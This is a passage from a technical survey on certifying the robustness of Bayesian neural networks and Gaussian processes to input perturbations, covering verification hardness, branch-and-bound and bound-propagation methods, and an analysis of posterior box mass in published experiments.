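Berrada and colleagues extend the requirement to random noise. For every noise distribution in a given family, the probability of each class, averaged over both the noise and the networks, must stay below the limit. If the family contains every fixed perturbation in T, the model must also be unsure at every point. If it contains only spread-out noise, the requirement is weaker, because high confidence at a few points can average out.

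### Robustness to the prior, likelihood and loss

In statistics, "Bayesian robustness" usually has an older meaning, which is that a conclusion still holds when the statistician varies the prior, the likelihood or the loss and keeps the input fixed. James Berger, whose textbook on decision theory Wicker and colleagues cite, was a leading advocate of replacing a single prior with a class of plausible ones.

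In the earlier rain example, changing the prior can change the decision. With equal prior probabilities for the three functions, the forecast was 0.60, below the 0.75 at which the user cancels. If A has a prior probability of 0.7 and B and C have 0.15 each, the same data give a forecast of 0.79 and the user cancels. A certificate for every x in T would not show this sensitivity to the prior, because it is computed for a fixed posterior and loss.

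Joseph Kadane and David Chuang studied stable decision problems in 1978. Roughly, they call a problem stable if a decision that is nearly optimal under slightly wrong beliefs and a slightly wrong loss is still nearly optimal under the right ones. They found that squared loss is unstable when the unknown quantity can be any real number. Moving a probability of 0.001 to an outcome of 1,000,000 shifts the mean by about 1,000. Their criterion concerns the extra loss rather than whether the decision changes, so switching between two almost equally good choices does not make a problem unstable.

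James Watson and Chris Holmes (2016) considered all distributions within a given KL divergence of the model's and looked for the one with the highest expected loss. This worst-case distribution is found by multiplying the original probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, and then rescaling them. For the patient with an illness probability of 0.05, a KL divergence of 0.014 is enough to raise the probability to 1/11, where "ill" and "well" have the same expected loss under the unequal losses for the two errors.

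The worst case can also be taken over the true value of the unknown parameter. Coulson and Wells (2026), in *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, use a BNN with a fixed input as the prior for an unknown vector θ, which they estimate from one noisy observation under squared loss. A rule is minimax if no other rule has a smaller worst-case expected loss over all θ. They prove that the Bayes decision from a standard BNN prior is not minimax in three or more dimensions. The prior puts too little probability on large values of θ, so the estimate shrinks them too far towards zero. In five or more dimensions, they obtain a minimax rule by putting a suitable prior on the scale of the network's output.

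## Why every point cannot be checked in turn, and the models that mathematics can settle

To check Berrada and colleagues' condition for a classifier, one needs the smallest average lead of the true class i over each rival class j anywhere in T:

min over x in T of E[sᵢ(x, w) − sⱼ(x, w)]

Finding this number means solving one problem inside another, because T contains infinitely many inputs and the average E at each one is taken over every possible weight vector.

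A network's output is a non-convex function of its input, so it can have many local minima, and a search that always decreases the output may stop at one that is not the lowest. The average over the weights also usually has no closed-form expression. Adams and colleagues describe exact computation as infeasible for these reasons and look for bounds instead.

Reversing the order, by finding each network's worst input first and then averaging the results, gives a lower bound on the true minimum, but the bound can be very loose. In the earlier example with three networks and three points, each network's lowest probability for the true class was 0.1, so the bound is 0.1, while the true minimum of the average is 0.63.

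### What a grid of points can prove

Checking the decision at finitely many points in T, however many, proves nothing about the inputs in between unless there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Most networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The combination ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − h) + ReLU(x − 2h) is zero except between 0 and 2h, where it forms a spike of height h. Shifted and scaled, these three neurons can put a spike of any height between two checked points, so a network can be right at every checked point and still be wrong in between.

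A Lipschitz constant limits how much a model's output can change between grid points. Let g(x) be the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and let L be its Lipschitz constant, so that g changes by at most L times the largest change in any coordinate. If g is at least m at a grid point, it stays positive at every input less than m/L away. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is a cube with sides of 2ε, and checking one grid point covers a cube with sides of 2m/L. Covering the ball in d dimensions therefore takes about (εL/m)ᵈ points.

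If εL/m is below 1, checking the test input alone is enough. If the ratio is 2, checking the neighbourhood takes 1,024 points for an input with ten coordinates, but 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, for an image of 28 × 28 pixels. For a BNN, each point also requires an average over networks.

Multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change gives a valid L for a single network, and the posterior average of these products is a valid L for the BNN. However, the product is usually too large, because the layers seldom all stretch the same change as much as they can. If L is ten times too large, the grid needs 10ᵈ times as many points.

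### How hard the search is for ordinary networks

Even for a single network with fixed weights, no known method is fast in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their result covers properties that can be written as linear constraints on the inputs and outputs, and *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that these include adversarial robustness. A polynomial-time algorithm for this verification problem would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

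Deciding whether some input in T violates the property is NP-complete. Such an input, called an attack, is easy to check by running the network on it. No known form of proof that there are no attacks is always short, so a certificate can be harder to check than an attack.

The difficulty arises because ReLUs can encode a logical formula. Let inputs between 0 and 1 stand for statements, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or c" has the value 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), and "not a" has the value 1 − a. The output is the sum of the values of n clauses, minus a penalty of n times each input's distance from the nearer of 0 and 1, which ReLUs can also compute. The penalty ensures that the output is highest when every input is 0 or 1, so its maximum over the box is the largest number of clauses that can be true together. Proving that the output never reaches n therefore means proving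 that no assignment makes the whole formula true, which is a standard hard problem.

This network has one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that even such networks are hard to verify on any input set that contains an open region, including every ball around a test input, so restricting T to a small neighbourhood does not generally remove the difficulty.

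These are worst-case results, and many individual networks are easier to verify. Each ReLU is either active (its output equals its input) or inactive (its output is 0), and once every ReLU's state is known, the network is linear. A collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that the Reluplex algorithm delays splitting the problem into these cases. It first solves the linear constraints and uses the results to show that many ReLUs can have only one state. Katz and colleagues verified several properties of a family of 45 such networks this way. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which covers convolutional networks, likewise notes that many problems can be solved without the splits that guarantee the algorithm finishes.

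BNNs are at least as hard to verify in general, because an ordinary network is a BNN whose posterior puts all its probability on one weight vector. If the posterior is a finite list of N networks, as with HMC, their average in regression is one ReLU network with N times as many neurons. The average of a hundred collision-avoidance networks would have 30,000 ReLUs. If the posterior is continuous, a solver would have to treat the weights as unknowns too, so their products with the inputs would no longer be linear.

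The average can also be hard to compute exactly at a single input. Suppose a network's biases (the constants added at each neuron) are independent coin flips, 0 or 1, and the remaining weights make the output 1 when the biases satisfy a given formula and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, so computing it exactly amounts to counting them, which is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist. Estimating the average is much easier, because the number of samples that Hoeffding's inequality requires does not depend on the number of biases. Sampling inputs at random gives no similar guarantee about the worst input, which may lie in a tiny part of T.

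### Linear models with exact answers

In Bayesian linear regression, the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs, wᵀx = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, plus Gaussian noise. If the prior is Gaussian and the noise variance is known, the posterior is Gaussian too, and matrix algebra gives its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The predictive distribution at x is Gaussian with mean μᵀx, so the Bayes decision is μᵀx under both squared and absolute loss.

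If each coordinate can move by at most ε, the decision rises most when every coordinate with a positive mean weight moves up by ε and every coordinate with a negative one moves down by ε. The rise is ε(|μ₁| + … + |μ_d|), written ε‖μ‖₁, and the largest fall is the same size. For μ = (2, −1), x = (1, 1) and ε = 0.1, the decision at x is 1 and the largest change is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The decisions in the ball therefore run from 0.7, at (0.9, 1.1), to 1.3, at (1.1, 0.9). If S runs from 0.5 to 1.5, the decision is robust. For an image of 784 pixels, the sum has 784 terms.

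Probit classification gives class 1 the probability Φ(wᵀx), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The exact posterior is not Gaussian, but practitioners often approximate it by a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Under this approximation the predictive probability has a formula:

p₁(x) = Φ(μᵀx / √(1 + xᵀΣx))

Under 0-1 loss the decision is class 1 when p₁ exceeds one half, which happens exactly when μᵀx is positive. The decision is therefore robust exactly when |μᵀx| at the test input is greater than ε‖μ‖₁. With the numbers above, it is robust for every ε below 1/3.

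The posterior variance does not affect the prediction here because it appears only in the denominator, which is always positive. It does affect the prediction when the two errors have different losses, as in the rule of Lacoste-Julien and colleagues. If class 1 is predicted only when its probability exceeds c, the condition becomes μᵀx > b√(1 + xᵀΣx), where Φ(b) = c.

Suppose that wrongly choosing class 1 costs 7 and wrongly choosing class 0 costs 3, so that c = 0.7. Keep μ = (2, −1) and ε = 0.1, and let the two weights be independent with equal variance:

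| Variance of each weight | p₁ at (1, 1) | p₁ at (0.9, 1.1) | Decision over the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.74 | class 1 throughout |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.66 | changes |

Unequal losses can also make the search harder. If the threshold is below one half, certifying class 1 means minimising a convex function, which standard solvers do efficiently. If it is above one half, the function is concave and its minimum is at a corner of the box, which has 2ᵈ corners in d dimensions.

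### Gaussian processes

Under a Gaussian process (GP), the values of a random function at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. The common squared-exponential kernel is proportional to exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²), so the covariance falls as the inputs move apart, at a rate set by the length-scale ℓ. After training on N points, the posterior at x is Gaussian with

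mean μ̄(x) = Σᵢ tᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

variance v̄(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ S k(x)

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs. The numbers tᵢ and the matrix S come from the training data and do not depend on x. In regression under squared loss, the decision is μ̄(x), so no integral over weights remains. The search does remain, because μ̄ is a sum of hills and hollows centred on the training inputs.

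*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) carries out this search by branch and bound, which alternates between bounding a function over a box and cutting the box into smaller ones. Cutting tightens the bounds. For example, let the prediction be μ̄(x) = exp(−x²/2) + exp(−(x − 2)²/2), with x between 0.5 and 1.5. Each term lies between 0.32 and 0.88, which bounds the sum between 0.65 and 1.77. The true range is only 1.207 to 1.213, because one term falls as the other rises. Bounding each half of the interval separately gives a combined range of 0.93 to 1.49. Using four quarters gives 1.06 to 1.36, which proves that the prediction never falls below 1.

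Patanè and colleagues use tighter bounds than these constants. For the squared-exponential kernel, they place each kernel value between two linear functions of the squared distance to the training point, then optimise the sum of those functions exactly. They find an upper bound on the variance by solving a convex problem. For the lower bound, the problem is concave and NP-hard to solve exactly, so they relax it to about 2N linear programs.

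For two-class probit classification, the class probability is Φ(μ̄/√(λ⁻² + v̄)), where μ̄ is the mean, v̄ is the variance and λ is a scale factor. To bound this probability from below over the box, take the lowest possible mean and pair it with the highest possible variance if that mean is positive, or the lowest possible variance if it is negative. Under 0-1 loss, bounds on the mean alone would settle the decision, as in the linear case. The variance bounds matter when the two kinds of error have different losses, and for guarantees about confidence.

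To find the lowest probability in T, the algorithm keeps a list of boxes, each with a lower bound on the probability inside it. It evaluates the model at actual points, and the smallest value found is an upper bound on the minimum. At each step it takes the box with the lowest bound, cuts it in half along a randomly chosen coordinate and computes new bounds for the halves. It stops when the lowest lower bound and this upper bound differ by less than a chosen tolerance, though the bounds are still valid if a user stops it earlier.

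In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2019) proved that the gap between the bounds falls below any positive tolerance after finitely many steps if the posterior mean and variance are Lipschitz continuous. Patanè and colleagues extended the method to regression and to many more kernels. The result can be inconclusive only if the lowest probability in the neighbourhood is within the tolerance of the decision threshold.

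The number of steps can still grow exponentially with the number of coordinates that vary. With three or more classes, the method also divides the space of latent values (the values before conversion to probabilities) into about 1/tolerance^m boxes for m classes. At a tolerance of 0.01, that is about a million boxes for three classes and 10²⁰ for ten.

Blaas and colleagues measured the running time on images of the digits 3 and 8, reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. They let between one and ten pixels vary, chosen by an algorithm that finds distinctive parts of an image, and averaged the time over 50 test images. When each pixel could move by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the time rose from under 5 seconds to almost 250 seconds once more than seven pixels varied. When each could move by up to 0.125, the computation took a few seconds for ten pixels. These guarantees do not cover changes to the other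 186 or more pixels.

The bounds also proved that adversarial examples existed where a gradient-based attack found none, both on a synthetic two-dimensional problem and on digit images. In the synthetic problem, the gradient near the test point pointed away from the decision boundary, so even a larger perturbation did not help the attack.

Blaas and colleagues compared two approximations to the posterior by the gap between the highest and lowest class probability in T. On the synthetic data and the digits, expectation propagation gave gaps about five times smaller than the Laplace approximation, and its posterior was closer to one from HMC. On spam emails, the two approximations differed less in both gap and distance from HMC. They conclude that a more accurate posterior makes a GP more robust, but three datasets are weak evidence for this. A small gap also does not guarantee a stable decision,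 since a narrow range can contain the threshold. Patanè and colleagues later found that more training data reduced the gap for two of three sparse approximations (which summarise the data by fewer points), but not for the third.

### Guarantees for every input, and for sampled functions

The methods above cover the neighbourhood of one test input. *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) instead covers attacks that start from any input in the domain. It bounds how many coordinates an attacker must change, each to any allowed value, to turn a confident classification into a confident misclassification.

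Smith and colleagues first bound how much changing each coordinate can raise the latent mean, whatever the values of the other coordinates. They then add these bounds, largest first, until the total reaches t, the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the latent means at the training points. If the bounds are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 and t is 2, changing two coordinates can raise the latent mean by at most 1.6, so an attacker must change at least three. They set t from the training data because, with a fixed threshold, a model whose outputs are all close to zero would score well.

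Bounding each coordinate's effect requires the maximum of a sum of kernels. Here a grid can provably bound that maximum, because the kernel's smoothness is known. If the weights are positive and the grid has spacing s in d dimensions, the true maximum is at most exp(s²d/8ℓ²) times the largest value on the grid. When s is half the length-scale ℓ, this factor is about 1.06 in two dimensions but about 23 in 100 dimensions. Smith and colleagues therefore project the training points onto a few dimensions, which can only bring the points closer together and so never lowers the maximum.

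The paper's bound ignores the posterior variance. This is safe for jumps from a confident prediction of one class to a confident prediction of the other, because variance pulls both probabilities towards one half and so makes the jump smaller. It would not be safe for changes that stay on one side of one half, where a change in variance alone can move the probability. The method handles only two classes, and the paper calls the bound "arguably still quite loose".

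*Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2018) instead bounds the probability that a function drawn from the posterior changes by more than δ somewhere in T. This probability is close to 1 − P_safe. The paper gives an example of ten independent values, each safe with probability 0.85. All ten are safe with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20, so checking each point separately is not enough.

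Cardelli and colleagues' proof uses the Borell–TIS inequality, which *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) also applies to control systems. For a Gaussian process with mean zero, the probability that its maximum exceeds the expected maximum by r is at most exp(−r²/2σ²), where σ² is the largest variance in T. Cardelli and colleagues set r by subtracting from δ both the largest change in the posterior mean and an upper bound on the expected maximum of the random part. If r is 0.15 and the function's change has a standard deviation of at most 0.05, the probability of a change greater than δ is at most exp(−4.5), or about 0.01. The theorem applies only if r is positive, so the posterior mean must change by less than δ in the relevant direction. In regression, this condition limits how far the Bayes decision can move in that direction.

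They compared the bound with an estimate from 10,000 sampled functions, each evaluated at 2,025 grid points in two dimensions. The sampling estimate is too low because a function can exceed δ between grid points, while the theorem covers all of T. For images of handwritten digits, they let only small patches vary, and a fine enough grid was no longer feasible. Allowing each pixel to change by 0.15 instead of 0.05 almost doubled the bound for some patches and barely changed it for others.

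### Why the Gaussian process methods do not carry over to BNNs

The GP methods need a Gaussian latent value at each input and explicit formulas for its mean and variance. Some partly Bayesian networks meet the first condition. If only the last layer's weights are random and their posterior is Gaussian, the output at each x is Gaussian. Its mean is the output of an ordinary network that uses the average last-layer weights. Under squared loss, checking the decision therefore means verifying that one network.

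When earlier layers are random too, the output is generally not Gaussian, even if every weight is. For example, let the output be v·ReLU(ux), where u and v are independent standard Gaussian variables and x is positive. The output is 0 whenever u is negative, so it is 0 with probability one half, which is impossible for a Gaussian variable with nonzero variance. BNNs with suitable priors approach GPs as their layers become infinitely wide, and Cardelli and colleagues chose a kernel that corresponds to such networks. But their guarantee is exact for the GP and approximate for a finite network.

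If the latent value is not Gaussian, its mean does not determine the decision, even with two classes and 0-1 loss. In the earlier logit example, the average logit was positive but the Bayes decision was class 0. A Gaussian with the same mean would have given class 1, whatever its variance.

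## Guaranteed bounds from dividing up the weights

The distribution of a BNN's output seldom has a simple formula, but the posterior over its weights often does. VI usually gives an independent Gaussian for each weight, and HMC gives a finite list of weight vectors. Wicker and colleagues use the weight posterior to bound the predictive probabilities for every input in T. They group similar networks into boxes, bound the outputs that any network in a box can give anywhere in T, and average these bounds over the posterior. The method extends one that Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) introduced for probabilistic robustness in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*. The extended method appeared as a preprint in 2023 and was published in 2024, and the two versions report largely different experiments.

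### The bound and its proof

A box is a set of weight vectors defined by a range for each weight. The algorithm repeatedly draws a weight vector from the posterior and builds a box around it by extending each weight by a margin in both directions, which gives boxes J₁, …, J_k. Suppose for now that they do not overlap. For each box, the algorithm computes the posterior mass Pᵢ, the probability that a weight vector drawn from the posterior lies in Jᵢ. It also computes a lower bound mᵢ and an upper bound Mᵢ on the probability that any network in the box gives to a chosen class c at any input in T.

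The remaining mass, R = 1 − (P₁ + … + P_k), belongs to networks outside all the boxes. These networks could output anything, so the lower bound has to count them as giving class c a probability of 0, and the upper bound as giving it a probability of 1:

Σᵢ Pᵢmᵢ ≤ p_c(x) ≤ Σᵢ PᵢMᵢ + R for every x in T.

For any x in T, the predictive probability p_c(x) is an integral over all weight vectors, which splits into a part for each box and a part for everything outside the boxes. In box i, every network gives class c a probability of at least mᵢ, so that part is at least Pᵢmᵢ. The part outside is at least 0. Adding these minimum values gives the lower bound, and the same argument with the highest values gives the upper bound. Neither bound depends on x, so both hold throughout T.

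The algorithm picks the boxes at random, but the bounds are guaranteed rather than statistical estimates, because the proof works for any boxes. An unlucky choice only makes the bounds looser.

Take two classes and three boxes:

| | Posterior mass | Lowest probability of class 1 | Highest probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Box 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Box 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
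| Outside | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The lower bound is 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.70, and the upper bound is 0.475 + 0.24 + 0.06 + 0.1 = 0.875. Under 0-1 loss, the Bayes decision is therefore class 1 for every input in T. If the loss for wrongly choosing class 1 is three times the loss for wrongly choosing class 0, the threshold is 0.75. This lies between the bounds, so they do not show whether the same decision holds for every input in T.

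The gap between the bounds is 0.175, of which 0.1 comes from the uncovered mass and 0.075 from the spread of outputs within the boxes. The gap is always at least as large as the uncovered mass. Certifying a class probability above one half requires boxes that together hold more than half of the posterior mass.

With three or more classes, the same argument applies to the difference between the true class's probability and a rival class's. The worst value of this difference outside the boxes is −1. Using the difference avoids comparing probabilities from different inputs, which made the earlier test on separate class ranges too strict.

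The boxes also give bounds on probabilistic robustness. The lower bound on P_safe is the total mass of the boxes whose output ranges show that every network in the box is safe throughout T. The upper bound is one minus the total mass of the boxes in which a single input in T makes every network unsafe.

Boxes around random samples can overlap, so adding their masses can count some networks twice. The intersection of two boxes is also a box, so its mass is easy to compute. For example, two boxes with masses of 0.5 and 0.3 and an intersection of 0.2 cover 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the posterior. With more boxes, the sum of their masses minus the masses of all pairwise intersections is still a lower bound on the covered mass. This bound, a Bonferroni inequality, can be very weak. Three identical boxes of mass 0.5 give a bound of 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, although they cover half of the posterior.

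### Carrying ranges through the network

Finding mᵢ and Mᵢ exactly would be at least as hard as verifying a single network, so Wicker and colleagues use bound propagation, which computes ranges guaranteed to contain the outputs of each layer in turn. Verifiers for ordinary networks already did this with fixed weights and a range for each input. With a box of weights, each weight has a range too.

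A neuron multiplies each of its inputs z by a weight W and adds up the products. The product Wz is linear in each factor when the other is fixed, so if W and z each lie in a range, Wz takes its smallest and largest values when both factors are at an end of their range. If W lies between −1 and 2 and z between 1 and 3, the four products of the endpoints are −1, −3, 2 and 6, so Wz lies between −3 and 6.

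Adding the lowest products and the lowest bias gives the lowest possible sum, and adding the highest products and the highest bias gives the highest. Applying an increasing activation function such as ReLU to these two sums gives the ends of the neuron's output range. The output ranges are then the input ranges for the next layer. This procedure is called interval bound propagation (IBP).

The last layer gives a range for each logit. The lowest possible probability of class c comes from combining its lowest logit with the highest logits of the other classes. In a two-class problem, if the first logit lies between 1 and 2 and the second between −1 and 0.5, the probability of the first class is between 0.62 and 0.95.

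IBP treats the inputs to each layer as if they could vary independently, but neurons in the same layer depend on the same x. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but IBP gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors usually grow with each layer.

Linear bound propagation reduces them by enclosing each neuron's output between two linear functions of the input and the weights. In the example, both neurons have the linear bound x, so the difference cancels to 0. For a ReLU whose input s lies between −1 and 3, the line 0.75(s + 1) is an upper bound because it equals the ReLU at both ends of that range and lies above it in between.

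A product of a weight and an input is not linear, so it needs linear bounds of its own. Let W_L and z_L be the lowest values of W and z. Both W − W_L and z − z_L are at least 0, and so is their product. Multiplying out gives

Wz ≥ W_L z + z_L W − W_L z_L.

This is one of McCormick's inequalities, and a similar one gives an upper bound. With the ranges above, the lower bound becomes Wz ≥ −z + W + 1. It is exact at W = −1 and z = 3, but at W = 2 and z = 3 it gives 0, while the true product is 6. Linear bounds are therefore still loose when a box is wide.

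For one box, the cost of IBP is proportional to the number of layers times the size of the largest weight matrix. Linear bounds multiply this by the number of layers again. In their 2020 tests on an aircraft network with 512 hidden neurons, Wicker and colleagues found that linear bounds took about five times as long. For one property they raised the lower bound on P_safe from 0.970 to 0.987. (A coding error, described below, casts doubt on the absolute values.)

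### Each box has its own worst input

The lowest values mᵢ can come from different inputs, but an attacker must choose one input for the whole model. This is why the earlier example with three networks and three points gave a bound of 0.1 instead of 0.63. Exact output ranges and full coverage of the posterior would not remove this error.

Splitting T does remove it. One computes a bound for each part of T and takes the lowest. If each part contains one of the three points, the bound is 0.63. Smaller parts also give narrower ranges at every layer.

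Splitting works best with few inputs, because the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of inputs split, as the number of points in a grid does. Cutting each input range in half gives only 16 parts for an aircraft network with four inputs. For an image, only a few pixels' ranges can be cut before there are too many parts, so the other pixels still vary over their full ranges in every part.

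### Uncovered mass in regression

For a class probability, the uncovered mass R widens the gap between the bounds by at most R. For regression under squared loss, the Bayes decision is the mean output, and a network's output usually has no upper or lower limit. Networks outside the boxes could then move the mean by any amount, so the bounds are −∞ and ∞ whenever R is positive. A Gaussian posterior gives some probability to weights of every size, so no finite set of bounded boxes can bring R to zero.

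One solution is to limit the output. Suppose an engineer clips every network's prediction of concrete strength to between 0 and 100 megapascals. If R = 0.02, the uncovered networks add only 2 megapascals to the gap. The certificate then applies to the clipped model. Cutting off the tails of the posterior also works, but again changes the model.

The problem does not arise under absolute loss, because a small share of extreme networks cannot move the median arbitrarily far. In an appendix to the preprint, Wicker and colleagues show how to bound the median as long as R is below one half. Suppose the three boxes with masses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 have lowest outputs of 4, 3 and 1 and highest outputs of 5, 4 and 3. At every input in T, at least 80% of the posterior gives an output of 3 or more, and at least 90% gives an output of 5 or less. The median output therefore lies between 3 and 5, whatever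 the uncovered networks predict. (This median is the Bayes decision if the outcome has no noise around the network's output.)

The preprint includes two regression tasks, predicting the strength of concrete and the output of a power plant. For both, it reports probabilistic robustness, which has finite bounds because it is a probability.

### How much of the posterior a box contains

When the posterior is an independent Gaussian for each weight, the mass of a box is a product with one factor per weight. Each factor is the probability that the weight lies in its range. If a box is centred on the posterior mean and extends γ standard deviations in each direction, its mass for n weights is

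erf(γ/√2)ⁿ,

where erf is the error function and erf(γ/√2) is the probability that a Gaussian variable lies within γ standard deviations of its mean. For γ = 2.5 this probability is 0.9876, which looks high, but raising it to a power in the thousands gives a tiny number.

Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) point out this exponential decline in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*. In their example, a box of three standard deviations holds less than 8% of the posterior probability for a network with only 1,000 weights.

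Applying the formula to the preprint's reported margins gives the following masses. The weight counts come from the stated architectures, except for the traffic-sign network, where the preprint gives the total.

| Network | Weights | Margin in standard deviations | Largest possible mass of one box | Margin needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 1,001 | 2 | 6 × 10⁻²¹ | 3.69 |
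| Collision avoidance | 1,255 | 2.5 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.75 |
| Handwritten digits | 101,770 | 2.5 | about 10⁻⁵⁵² | 4.73 |
| Traffic signs | 471,000 | 3 | about 10⁻⁵⁵³ | 5.04 |

These are best cases, because the algorithm centres its boxes on sampled weight vectors instead of the mean. The expected mass of a box around a random sample is erf(γ/2)ⁿ, which is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for the collision-avoidance network.

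These masses conflict with the preprint's results. It reports using five boxes for the collision-avoidance and digit networks, ten for the regression networks and three for the traffic signs. Five boxes of 2.5 standard deviations hold less than one millionth of the collision-avoidance posterior, so the gap between the bounds should be almost 1, but the preprint reports an average gap of 0.08 for VI. For a gap that small, the boxes must hold at least 92% of the posterior. Even a single box centred on the mean would need a margin of about four standard deviations to hold that much.

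Other details of the preprint make the conflict worse. Its pseudocode multiplies the margin by each weight's variance instead of its standard deviation, which makes the boxes narrower if the standard deviations are below 1. In its introduction, the collision-avoidance networks have about 5,000 weights instead of 1,255, which would reduce the mass further. Correcting for overlaps can only lower the total.

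One possible explanation is an error that Batten and colleagues found in the official code for the 2020 paper. It affected the computed value of P_safe, and their correction concerns how to add up the masses of overlapping boxes. The 2020 pseudocode merges overlapping boxes one coordinate at a time. If this means taking the full range that two boxes span in every coordinate, the merged box contains weight vectors that were in neither. For example, two unit squares that overlap in a quarter of their area cover a total area of 1.75, but the square that spans both has an area of 2.25. With thousands of weights, the overstatement could be far larger.

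The correction applies to the 2020 code for probabilistic robustness. It does not show how the code behind the later decision bounds computes the mass, so the conflict remains unresolved. The theorem is correct either way, but the preprint's numbers for VI posteriors do not follow from its printed formula and settings.

HMC posteriors do not have this problem. Each of the N samples is a single point with mass 1/N, so the algorithm can use a margin of zero. If it propagates every sample, R is zero, and the bounds are finite in regression too. Each sample it leaves out adds 1/N to the uncovered mass.

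### Wider boxes or more boxes

The preprint estimates that the number of boxes must grow with the square of the number of hidden neurons to keep the error constant. Batten and colleagues argue, however, that the number must grow exponentially if the margin is fixed. Covering 80% of the collision-avoidance posterior would take at least five million boxes of 2.5 standard deviations, even if none overlapped and all had the largest possible mass.

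Widening a box is much more effective. The margin needed for 80% coverage grows only from 3.75 to 4.73 standard deviations when the number of weights rises from 1,255 to 101,770. But a wider box includes more extreme networks, which may make its output ranges too wide to be useful.

Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, all equal to 1, and each weight has a posterior standard deviation of 0.01. With a margin of 4.73 standard deviations, each weight can move by 0.0473, so the sum can move by 4.73. Under the posterior, the standard deviation of the sum is only 0.1, because independent deviations mostly cancel. The box therefore allows the sum to move by 47 standard deviations, since it includes the case where all 100 weights are at the unfavourable end of their ranges at once, which almost never happens.

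If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.00001 instead, the same margin moves the sum by less than 0.005. Batten and colleagues report standard deviations of about this size in the digit networks from the 2020 paper. Boxes work well on such posteriors, but the networks drawn from them are nearly identical, so averaging them adds little over using a single network.

Because the bound holds for any boxes, a user can try several margins and keep the best result. Suppose that three boxes have the same centre, and that the lowest probability of the true class falls as the boxes grow:

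| Box | Mass | Lowest probability in the box | Lower bound from this box alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Wide | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.495 |

Only the medium box certifies a probability above one half on its own. Combining the three boxes raises the certified probability to 0.765. The narrow box contributes 0.30 × 0.9, the part of the medium box outside the narrow one contributes 0.50 × 0.8, and the rest of the wide box contributes 0.19 × 0.5. The proof still applies because these regions do not overlap, and it does not require them to be boxes.

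Batten and colleagues choose the width automatically for probabilistic robustness. Their algorithm starts with a small box around a sampled weight vector, enlarges it step by step until bound propagation can no longer show that every network in it is safe, and keeps the last box that passed. A second version also uses the gradient of the output with respect to each weight to extend the box further in directions that do not make the output less safe.

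They compared both versions with fixed boxes, allowing each method the same number of bound propagations per image. They corrected the code for the fixed boxes and tuned their width by a search. For one-layer digit networks at ε = 0.025, the average lower bounds on P_safe were:

| Hidden neurons | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Growing boxes with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
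| 256 | 22.0% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| 512 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |

With all three methods, the average bound was lower for wider networks, although their accuracy was almost the same (94% to 96%). Most individual bounds were near 0% or 100%; for the network with 256 neurons, 89% of the correctly classified images had a bound above 99.9% or below 0.1%. On the colour images of CIFAR-10, growing boxes with gradients raised the average bound from 22.0% to 35.6%. The CIFAR-10 tests used ε = 0, so they cover variation in the weights but no change to the image.

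### Certificates for aircraft and digits

The preprint's largest experiment covers a system of 40 BNNs, each with 125 hidden neurons, that advises a pilot to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to do nothing. Wicker and colleagues divided all possible encounters with another aircraft into 1.8 million input sets and bounded P_safe for each, which took 61 hours on parallel hardware. They reported P_safe above 0.98 for 74% of the sets and below 0.05 for about 21%, and the bounds were inconclusive for the other 6%. The system was 92% accurate, so a sizeable share of its correct advice was not certified. The certified share was lowest for the strong turns, at 53% and 55%, which Wicker and colleagues attribute to a lack of training data for those turns.

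They then bounded the predictive probabilities on a coarser set of neighbourhoods. For VI, the gap between the upper and lower bounds averaged 0.08 and ranged from 0.035 to 0.16. For HMC, it averaged 0.11, with a maximum of 0.72. Part of each gap reflects real variation in the model's probability within T. The HMC networks had higher lower bounds on average, which Wicker and colleagues take as support for earlier findings that HMC posteriors are more robust. However, the unexplained mass for VI weakens the comparison.

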